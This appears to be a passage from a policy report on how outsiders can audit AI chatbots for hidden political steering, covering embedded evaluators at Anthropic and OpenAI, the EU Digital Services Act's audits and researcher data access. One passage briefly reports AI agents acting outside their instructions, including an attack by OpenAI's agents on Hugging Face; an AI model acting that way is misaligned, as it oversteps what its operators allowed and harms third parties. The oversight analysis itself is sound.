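A company can also disclose how it wants its model to behave. Anthropic's list for Claude includes avoiding unsolicited political opinions, preferring neutral terms to loaded ones, and making the best case for most viewpoints when asked. OpenAI based its reference answers on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. An auditor can then check whether the product does what the company promised, without having to define neutrality.

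A published system prompt is more specific, because it contains instructions the model receives. Anthropic says its prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers on politics but is not foolproof. The prompt applies only to Anthropic's own apps. Businesses that build products through the API can configure Claude to reflect their own views, so two chatbots running the same Claude model may follow different political instructions.

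Outsiders also can't confirm that a published prompt is complete, as the missing line in xAI's repository showed. Someone inside the company could check in an afternoon by comparing the published prompt with the one on the live system.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The promises followed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see the evidence can publish their conclusions instead.

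Anthropic began admitting outside evaluators in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that they have roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

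Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's August report for METR under earlier, worse terms that let the company veto publication (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Redactions mattered much more in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

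METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has announced the longest stay of the four, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI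 formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

This last rule would seriously hinder an audit of political steering, where the best evidence of intent may be a conversation. Suppose an employee told an evaluator that an executive had asked for gentler answers about a particular politician. Without a document or a measurable change in the product, the evaluator could publish the claim only with OpenAI's agreement.

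Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to carry out its assessment at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

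Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

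### Whether anyone inside is looking for political steering

None of the assessments these evaluators have described lists political bias or steering as a subject, though some would still give evaluators access to relevant evidence.

| Evaluator and host | Stated subject | Nearest connection to political steering |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, and staff who may know of political instructions |
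| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Records of what the model did during training |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Training data and records of changes to training |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Whether those tests would catch a model that manipulates its users |
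| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Signs of a preference that the model doesn't reveal |

Apollo tests whether a model disobeys its developer. A model steered toward an ideology does what its developer wants, so it could pass all of Apollo's tests.

OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on models during training and internal use. They would not cover a political instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt, a restricted list of news sources or an output filter, because these are part of the deployed product. The company's earlier outside tests had a similar focus. OpenAI says the subjects for GPT-5 included autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

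The companies have good reason to put risks such as cyberattacks first, since a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers does more obvious harm than one with a political slant. But the evaluators already have access, and adding a few narrow questions would take little extra work. They could check whether the live system prompt matches the published one, or whether the guidelines for raters mention any party or politician.

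### Who should choose and pay the examiner

An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access even when it takes no money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Neither could continue this work if the company declined to renew the arrangement. The company can also narrow the investigation in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the three outside researchers who looked into the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

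Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR's personal ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. They could still affect which questions it thinks to ask, and readers couldn't tell that from a published report.

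Money can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's main audience in the pilot is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting.

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but regulate their relations with companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. The proposal also calls for automated monitoring between full audits, which would suit system prompts because they can change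 overnight. However, its four categories of risk don't mention political steering.

One objection is that such standards are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether humans might lose control of AI, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She would rather see the evidence published. Political bias has the same problem, and Anthropic concedes that the term has no agreed definition. Cotra's objection has less force against a narrow audit. A company could state that its product contains no political instructions beyond those it has published, and an auditor could verify that without deciding what a neutral answer is.

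Several American proposals would have governments license private verifiers, which would compete to certify AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire one, and Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Licensing has a further drawback for political audits, because the government that grants the license may have its own view of what a neutral chatbot says.

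AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have reason to inspect carefully. This might work for hacking or physical injury, where victims can claim damages. It would do little about political steering, because a slanted answer seldom causes a loss that anyone can sue over, and an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to read the system prompt.

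Brundage and colleagues also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a pooled fund that AI companies pay into, with an outside body assigning the auditors. No company could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. But whoever ran the fund would gain the power to choose auditors, and companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a damaging report. Auditors would also still need access to a company's systems, which a fund can't force the company to give.

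## Risk assessments and paid audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The DSA requires the largest online services to undergo outside audits, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. It also requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to the group on 31 August 2026 by designating it a very large online search engine. The Commission gave OpenAI four months to prepare, so the duties start in January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

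### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. On the European Commission's list of designated services, that falls between Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. Google Search and Bing were the only search engines on the list until August.

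ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) puts its search users at 120.4 million a month in the six months to September 2025. But the law firm Slaughter and May notes that lawyers disagreed about whether an AI assistant could be a search engine, because the act predates the spread of chatbots.

Under Article 3(j), a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to query "in principle, all websites", whatever form the results take. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, even though some publishers block it, because Google's index also leaves out most web pages. Lorente and Gardhouse add that the EU AI Act describes how a search engine could be provided through a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. The Commission took a similar view and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

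ChatGPT often answers without searching, using only what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the act should cover these answers too, because they meet the same need and because a model's stored knowledge works somewhat like an index. Their argument is unconvincing because the rule for counting a search engine's users refers to indexed information, as they acknowledge, and a model's weights contain no list of pages it could send a reader to.

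*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests a simpler route. A company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and ordinary chat could be one of those systems. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the Commission has said its investigative powers extend to any related system "where applicable". However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, which suggests that it may treat parts of one product differently. The Commission had not published the text of the ChatGPT decision by 6 November.

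Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT searches on 46% of prompts. If that still holds, it is legally unclear whether the DSA covers more than half of its answers. This gap may matter less than it appears to for an audit of political steering, because the same product writes both kinds of answer. A slant from fine-tuning or the system prompt would often appear in answers based on a search too. An audit confined to those answers would mainly miss a slant that the retrieved sources happened to correct.

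### Chatbots inside other designated services

The Commission's list does not include Gemini, Grok, Copilot or Claude separately, but a chatbot built into a designated service can still come under the strictest rules. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if OpenAI had built it into a social network, as xAI did with Grok. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems under X's designation.

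| Product | Position under the strictest rules, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT when it searches the web | Designated as a search engine |
| ChatGPT when it answers without searching | Unclear |
| Grok inside X | Covered as part of X |
| Grok's own website and app | No separate designation |
| AI answers inside Google Search and Bing | Probably covered as part of those search engines |
| Gemini and Copilot as separate apps | No separate designation |
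| Claude | No designation |

The same model can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone uses it. X has to assess the risks of Grok's replies on the social network, but a user on Grok's own website may get a differently configured product that no DSA auditor has examined. This could change as the chatbots gain users. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, advises any company with search or recommendation features and many EU users to expect designation eventually.

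### From risk assessment to fine

Under Article 34, a designated company must assess its systemic risks every year, and also before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence

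The company has to consider how its algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It must also keep the supporting documents and give them to regulators on request. If OpenAI's staff discussed a political instruction while assessing election risks, those documents could contain the evidence of intent that outside researchers lack.

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the company's compliance at least once a year and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. With any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific changes. The company can reject a recommendation if it explains why. It publishes the audit report, its risk assessment and an account of what it did about the recommendations,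 but may remove confidential information.

The company must give the auditor all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for further access, but it would break the law by refusing relevant data to its DSA auditor. That auditor could compare ChatGPT's live system prompt with earlier versions, read the guidelines for raters, and run paired prompts through the consumer app.

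An auditor can't order the company to change anything, but the Commission can. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the Commission's usual steps, including requests for information, a formal investigation and preliminary findings. The company can respond before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. Fines can be up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also inspect a company's premises and order it to explain its algorithms.

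The European Commission can fine a platform for a poor risk assessment alone. In May 2026, it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. The fine came 19 months after the Commission opened the case and almost two years after it designated Temu as a very large online platform. The act sets no deadline for finishing such cases.

The audits are slow too. The first companies came under the strictest rules in August 2023, and their audit reports appeared about 15 months later. On the same timetable, the public would see OpenAI's first audit in spring 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it offers now.

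It is also unclear which changes to a chatbot require an extra assessment. Slaughter and May expects this duty to be demanding for AI companies because they update their products often. A new voice mode or shopping tool might qualify, but a company could easily decide that a one-line edit to the system prompt does not. In July 2025, edits of that kind changed Grok's answers to political questions.

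### Whether steering is a systemic risk

The DSA does not mention political bias, so a company has to assess it only if it could have a negative effect on something the act protects, most obviously "civic discourse and electoral processes".

The wording supports a broad reading because it covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, whether or not anyone intended them. The Commission could therefore act on a harmful slant without proving that a company had steered its model. Recital 84, an explanatory passage in the act, describes algorithmic amplification and curation as a source of risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that this applies to the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. A chatbot that favored one side's news outlets could also harm media pluralism, and the act lists such harm as a separate risk.

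Lorente and Gardhouse add that a search engine shows several sources while a chatbot gives a single, confident answer. Users have less reason to compare views, so they may not notice when one is missing. If a company secretly told a chatbot with 159 million users to disparage a candidate during a campaign, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an effect on the election.

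Good arguments also support a narrower reading. A tilt in a model's answers is not itself harm to public debate, and evidence that a slanted chatbot has changed an election is hard to obtain. Each ChatGPT answer goes to one person, and the product has no followers or reposts to spread it. The act also protects freedom of expression, and a regulator that treated a political viewpoint as a risk in itself would be deciding which lawful opinions a chatbot may favor.

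The act probably covers a hidden instruction about a candidate, or a secret list of permitted news sources, more clearly than it covers a lean of a few points on a questionnaire. Even where coverage is doubtful, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI had considered political slant, how it had measured it, and what it had done about the result.

The Commission has not yet settled how far this category extends. In December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election, it ordered TikTok to preserve records and opened proceedings over election risks. It has since issued five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, none of them about elections. They cover advertising records, researchers' access to data, addictive design, minors and the repeated recommendation of similar videos.

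### What the auditors checked

The first audit reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Only X received a negative opinion on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors withheld opinions on the main parts of those duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The other 14 services (74%) received positive opinions, some with comments.

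Those opinions mostly concern procedure. Auditors checked that a company had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. When they recommended changes, they usually asked for clearer policies or better records. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer rules on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

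*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel) shows how little these audits can reveal. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score its risks but does not seem to have asked whether they were good ones. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and let Meta define ambiguous terms, so EY checked Facebook partly against Meta's own reading of the law. EY also declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms may not work consistently or as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn.

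Holznagel argues that an algorithm's unreliability is a reason to test it. The Commission's rules for auditors partly explain auditors' caution about testing, because they require tests only when an auditor has "reasonable doubts" after examining the other evidence. The rules also require auditors to analyze whether a company assessed its risks diligently and whether its countermeasures work. Either would be hard to do for a recommender system or a chatbot without forming a view of how the system behaves.

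If OpenAI's auditor followed EY's approach to Meta and YouTube, it could confirm that OpenAI had a procedure for measuring political bias, accept the company's own definition of bias, and give no assurance about the model. The public would then learn little beyond what OpenAI has already published about its 500-question test.

Solarova and colleagues looked more closely at the methods used in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They examined narrower duties, such as letting users control their recommendations and not using profiling to target advertisements at minors. The audit firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard rooted in financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents and samples of code, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods are better suited to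 accounting controls, which seldom change unless someone changes them deliberately, than to software that a company constantly updates and retrains.

The auditors also applied different standards to the same duty. The ban on profiling minors for advertisements applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated ages.

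KPMG was more open about its difficulties, reporting that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommender system to say whether users' settings had worked throughout the year. It reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues found that auditors who admitted such limits tended to give negative conclusions, while those who made claims without supporting figures tended to give positive ones. Their sample is only four reports by two firms, and they could not see the confidential annexes, which may describe better tests. OpenAI's auditor would face the same problem as KPMG, because inspecting a system prompt on one day would not show what users received during the rest of the year.

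### The second and third rounds

All but two of the 19 services, AliExpress and X, kept the same auditor for the second round, published in late November 2025. Albert wrote about that round soon afterward but did not count the opinions, so the 74% figure applies only to the first round.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December, while companies were still publishing them. Most companies had treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but in 2026 they considered generative AI across all kinds of harm. Google, for example, added risks from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The review compares 12 services on the protection of minors, age checks, generative AI and scams, but not on political slant.

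The Commission is investigating whether Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledged that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described the risk as coming from content made elsewhere. A company could treat political bias the same way, by writing at length about foreign propaganda without mentioning its own system prompt.

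In the third round, FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push users toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning. A paid auditor can evidently disagree with its client on substance, but FTI's first negative opinion had not changed Pornhub's policy.

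### How X replaced its auditor

FTI had also audited X in the first round. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, but FTI still gave opinions on X's duties in that area. It found X non-compliant with Article 34(2), on what a risk assessment must consider, and Article 35(1), on measures to reduce risks.

According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected risks. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but did not provide that assessment. FTI also criticized X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected X to consider that leaving the posts up might add to the risk.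 FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to keep supporting documents, because it could not verify that X had created or kept them.

These findings were also about X's procedures. FTI established that X had not properly examined whether its feed favored a party or changed anyone's opinions, and an outside experiment could not have shown this. Unlike Gauthier and colleagues, who worked from outside, FTI did not measure either effect itself.

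X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty the Commission was investigating. As a result, no one could compare the two audits to see whether X had improved on the duties for which FTI gave negative opinions.

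BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty when the Commission is already investigating the company over it. EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions in its first Facebook audit, and KPMG on six in its first TikTok audit. EY said it did not have enough evidence to form an opinion because the investigation might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence". Albert adds that auditors have an unstated motive, since an auditor whose opinion clashed with the Commission's later decision could face legal claims or professional penalties.

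The stated reason has some merit, because the Commission can demand records that an auditor does not know exist, and an opinion that overlooked them could mislead the public. But any audit opinion is based on the evidence the auditor has obtained, and other evidence might turn up later. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty under investigation, and notes that confidential findings could be removed from the public version. An auditor worried about the Commission's evidence could also publish its findings and state what it had not seen.

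Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules require companies to do it periodically so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients. The timing does not prove that X hired BDO to avoid another negative opinion. But BDO's membership of the group made a withheld opinion predictable, and any other company under investigation could make the same choice. The investigation of Grok concerns sexual images, but it could also lead an auditor who followed the group's advice to withhold its opinion on X's systemic risks as a whole, including any from Grok's political answers.

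### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding on duties on which KPMG had given no opinion in TikTok's first audit. The finding concerns the For You feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has watched. The Commission objects that this can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted TikTok under Article 34 for not properly assessing how the feed's design creates these risks, and under Article 35 for not taking effective measures against them.

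TikTok had named some of the risks in its own assessment, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). An auditor who checked only whether TikTok had listed and scored them might have been satisfied, but the Commission's investigators examined the analysis behind the list and judged it inadequate. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's practice of recommending whatever keeps users engaged.

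The finding is not final, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes harm to mental health, which is easier to call negative than a change in someone's politics. The Commission opened proceedings over rabbit holes and other risks in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view, by which time an election campaign would be long over. Albert attributes the slow pace of such cases to the complexity of the rules and to the expected reaction from American companies and the Trump administration.

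The Commission can at least secure evidence early. In January 2025, it ordered X to preserve records, demanded information and requested access to some of its APIs. If it suspected that OpenAI had steered ChatGPT before an election, it could issue a similar order to preserve the prompt history and internal messages long before any decision. A paid auditor can request the same records but can obtain only those the company has kept.

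## Researchers' right to company data, and the limits of confidentiality

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers their own rights to a designated company's data, separate from those of the paid auditor and the Commission. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, such as posts on a social network. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which only researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain. OpenAI must honor both rights from January 2027.

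Both rights cover only research on systemic risks in the EU, though Article 40(4) also covers research on what a company does to reduce those risks. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what their research needs. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organization and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service.

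A newspaper would probably not count as a research organization, so the reporters who re-tested Grok could not have used Article 40(4) to get its prompts. The conditions also don't mention independence from political parties, so a party-funded institute could in principle qualify if it disclosed the funding and met the other conditions.

### Public data and the fine on X

A researcher who wants public data applies directly to the company, which decides whether the researcher qualifies. X turned nearly everyone away. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive.

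*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes what the Commission found in X's internal documents. For five months after the right took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. It mentioned only three employees working on them, all part-time. X also rejected researchers for being outside the EU, although the law allows them to be. It read "systemic risk" so narrowly that it could reject a study of attempts to influence elections in several countries because the study did not concern only the EU. The Commission rejected this interpretation. It also decided that X could not charge qualifying researchers for access or use its terms of service to forbid scraping, the automated copying of what the service displays.

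The Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures on 15 July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*. X promised free access, faster decisions, and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. X must carry out every recommendation from that audit, which is not required after an ordinary DSA audit. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the audit measures and the overall plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

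Even researchers who get access may receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, tested Instagram's and TikTok's official research tools. They used automated accounts to record what the two services showed during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched the tools for the same posts. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields the company sends to a user's browser. The fields missing from both tools were largely those that record the companies' own interventions, such as moderation labels and flags for posts they show to fewer people. An AI company could likewise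 supply a chatbot's answers without a record of which prompt or filter shaped them.

Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X can still block scrapers by technical means under its new terms. Researchers who are blocked can try suing. Democracy Reporting International and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, two Berlin organizations, sued X for public data in what EU DisinfoLab calls the first private enforcement action focused on data access. They won, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. But Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the act.

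### How a vetted request proceeds

Researchers who want non-public data apply through an online portal. They can send the application to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base, but the regulator in the company's base country always makes the decision. For Meta, X, TikTok and Google, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. OpenAI's EU company is also in Dublin. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

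The regulator has 80 working days to check the application against seven criteria covering purpose, affiliation, commercial independence, funding, security, necessity and publication. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand that sets out the data, the deadline and the conditions of access. It also publishes a summary of the request.

The company can then ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would create serious risks to the security of its service or to confidential information such as trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure. The regulator must consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access would prevent it. Commercial interests can justify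 changing how researchers see the data, but they don't automatically justify refusing access.

A company that disagrees with the regulator's decision has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides must appoint a mediator and begin within 20 working days, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The company pays for it, and the regulator can decline to take part. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time To Deliver*, add up the longest possible duration:

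80 (application) + 30 (company's objection) + 65 (mediation) = 175 working days

This is more than eight months, and it could be longer because the regulator can take more than 80 days in justified cases. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that a company can also appeal in Ireland if it believes the researcher has no right to any data.

### The first year of requests

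AlgorithmWatch, which had earlier studied Instagram feeds, first tried to use Article 40(4) on 17 February 2024. Its request concerned chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the delegated act did not take effect until late October 2025. AlgorithmWatch then applied again. According to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the new request concerns the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit a website after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google, which only Google can count. The figures could show whether the summaries are depriving news organizations of readers, but not whether the summaries favor one side.

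A team from two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025 for data about political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules, which are close to what an auditor of a chatbot would want. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026. Two of the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi, report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the team failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved that they worked for a research organization, partly because their documents were not in English or Irish. They had also given too little detail about their commercial independence, data security, need for the data, and publication plans.

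Their list omits two criteria, disclosure of funding and a connection to systemic risk. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted paid political content during an election as a suitable subject, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to study political steering. But the applicants were experienced, and two of them had taken part in a pilot project on these procedures. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to be involved from the start, and a small research group may not have such help.

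National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media companies, though some concerned AI features. No researcher had obtained any data by then, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

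*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported that regulators had still approved no applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch's account describes only a request.

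*Moving targets, moving politics*, a review of researchers' access to social media data, treats friction over Article 40 as evidence that the rules are working. This is plausible when the friction comes from companies, since they have little reason to resist a rule that does not burden them. It is less convincing for Article 40(4), because the applications had stalled with the regulators before any company had to respond.

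### An election month on ChatGPT

Suppose an EU country holds an election in April 2027, and a university team suspects that ChatGPT favored one side's news outlets during the campaign. The team wants the system prompts OpenAI used that month, with their dates, and the rules that determined which sources ChatGPT searched and cited. The table shows what the team could expect to get. The entries for the two research rights are predictions, because no regulator has yet decided a request about ChatGPT.

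| What the team wants | Public-data right, Article 40(12) | Vetted right, Article 40(4) | Commission's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and citations in response to test questions | Yes, if they count as publicly accessible | Rarely needed | Yes |
| Dated system prompts | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Source-ranking rules | No | Possibly, in a secure room | Yes |
| Counts of the outlets cited to real users | No | Probably | Yes |
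| Messages about why someone changed a prompt | No | Very unlikely | Yes |

The public-data right could still help the team considerably. If the Commission applied its reasoning about X to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not use its terms of service to stop qualifying researchers from automatically collecting answers in the consumer app. OpenAI might object that an answer isn't publicly accessible data, because it doesn't exist until a user asks for it and only that user sees it. The act does not define the term. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues against reading it narrowly, since the requirement that researchers use only necessary and proportionate data already protects competing interests. But the team would have to collect the answers during the campaign, because it couldn't query the April version later.

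Vetted researchers' right of access also depends on the word "data", which is undefined. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found that companies interpret "data" in Article 40 as aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. A system prompt would not qualify under that interpretation, because it is a text that company staff wrote. The delegated act supports a broader interpretation, since its examples of data include information about how a service personalizes recommendations, the results of tests of new features, and the change logs of moderation systems. A dated prompt history is a kind of change log, and choosing sources is much like recommending content. However, the drafters wrote these examples with social networks and online shops in mind.

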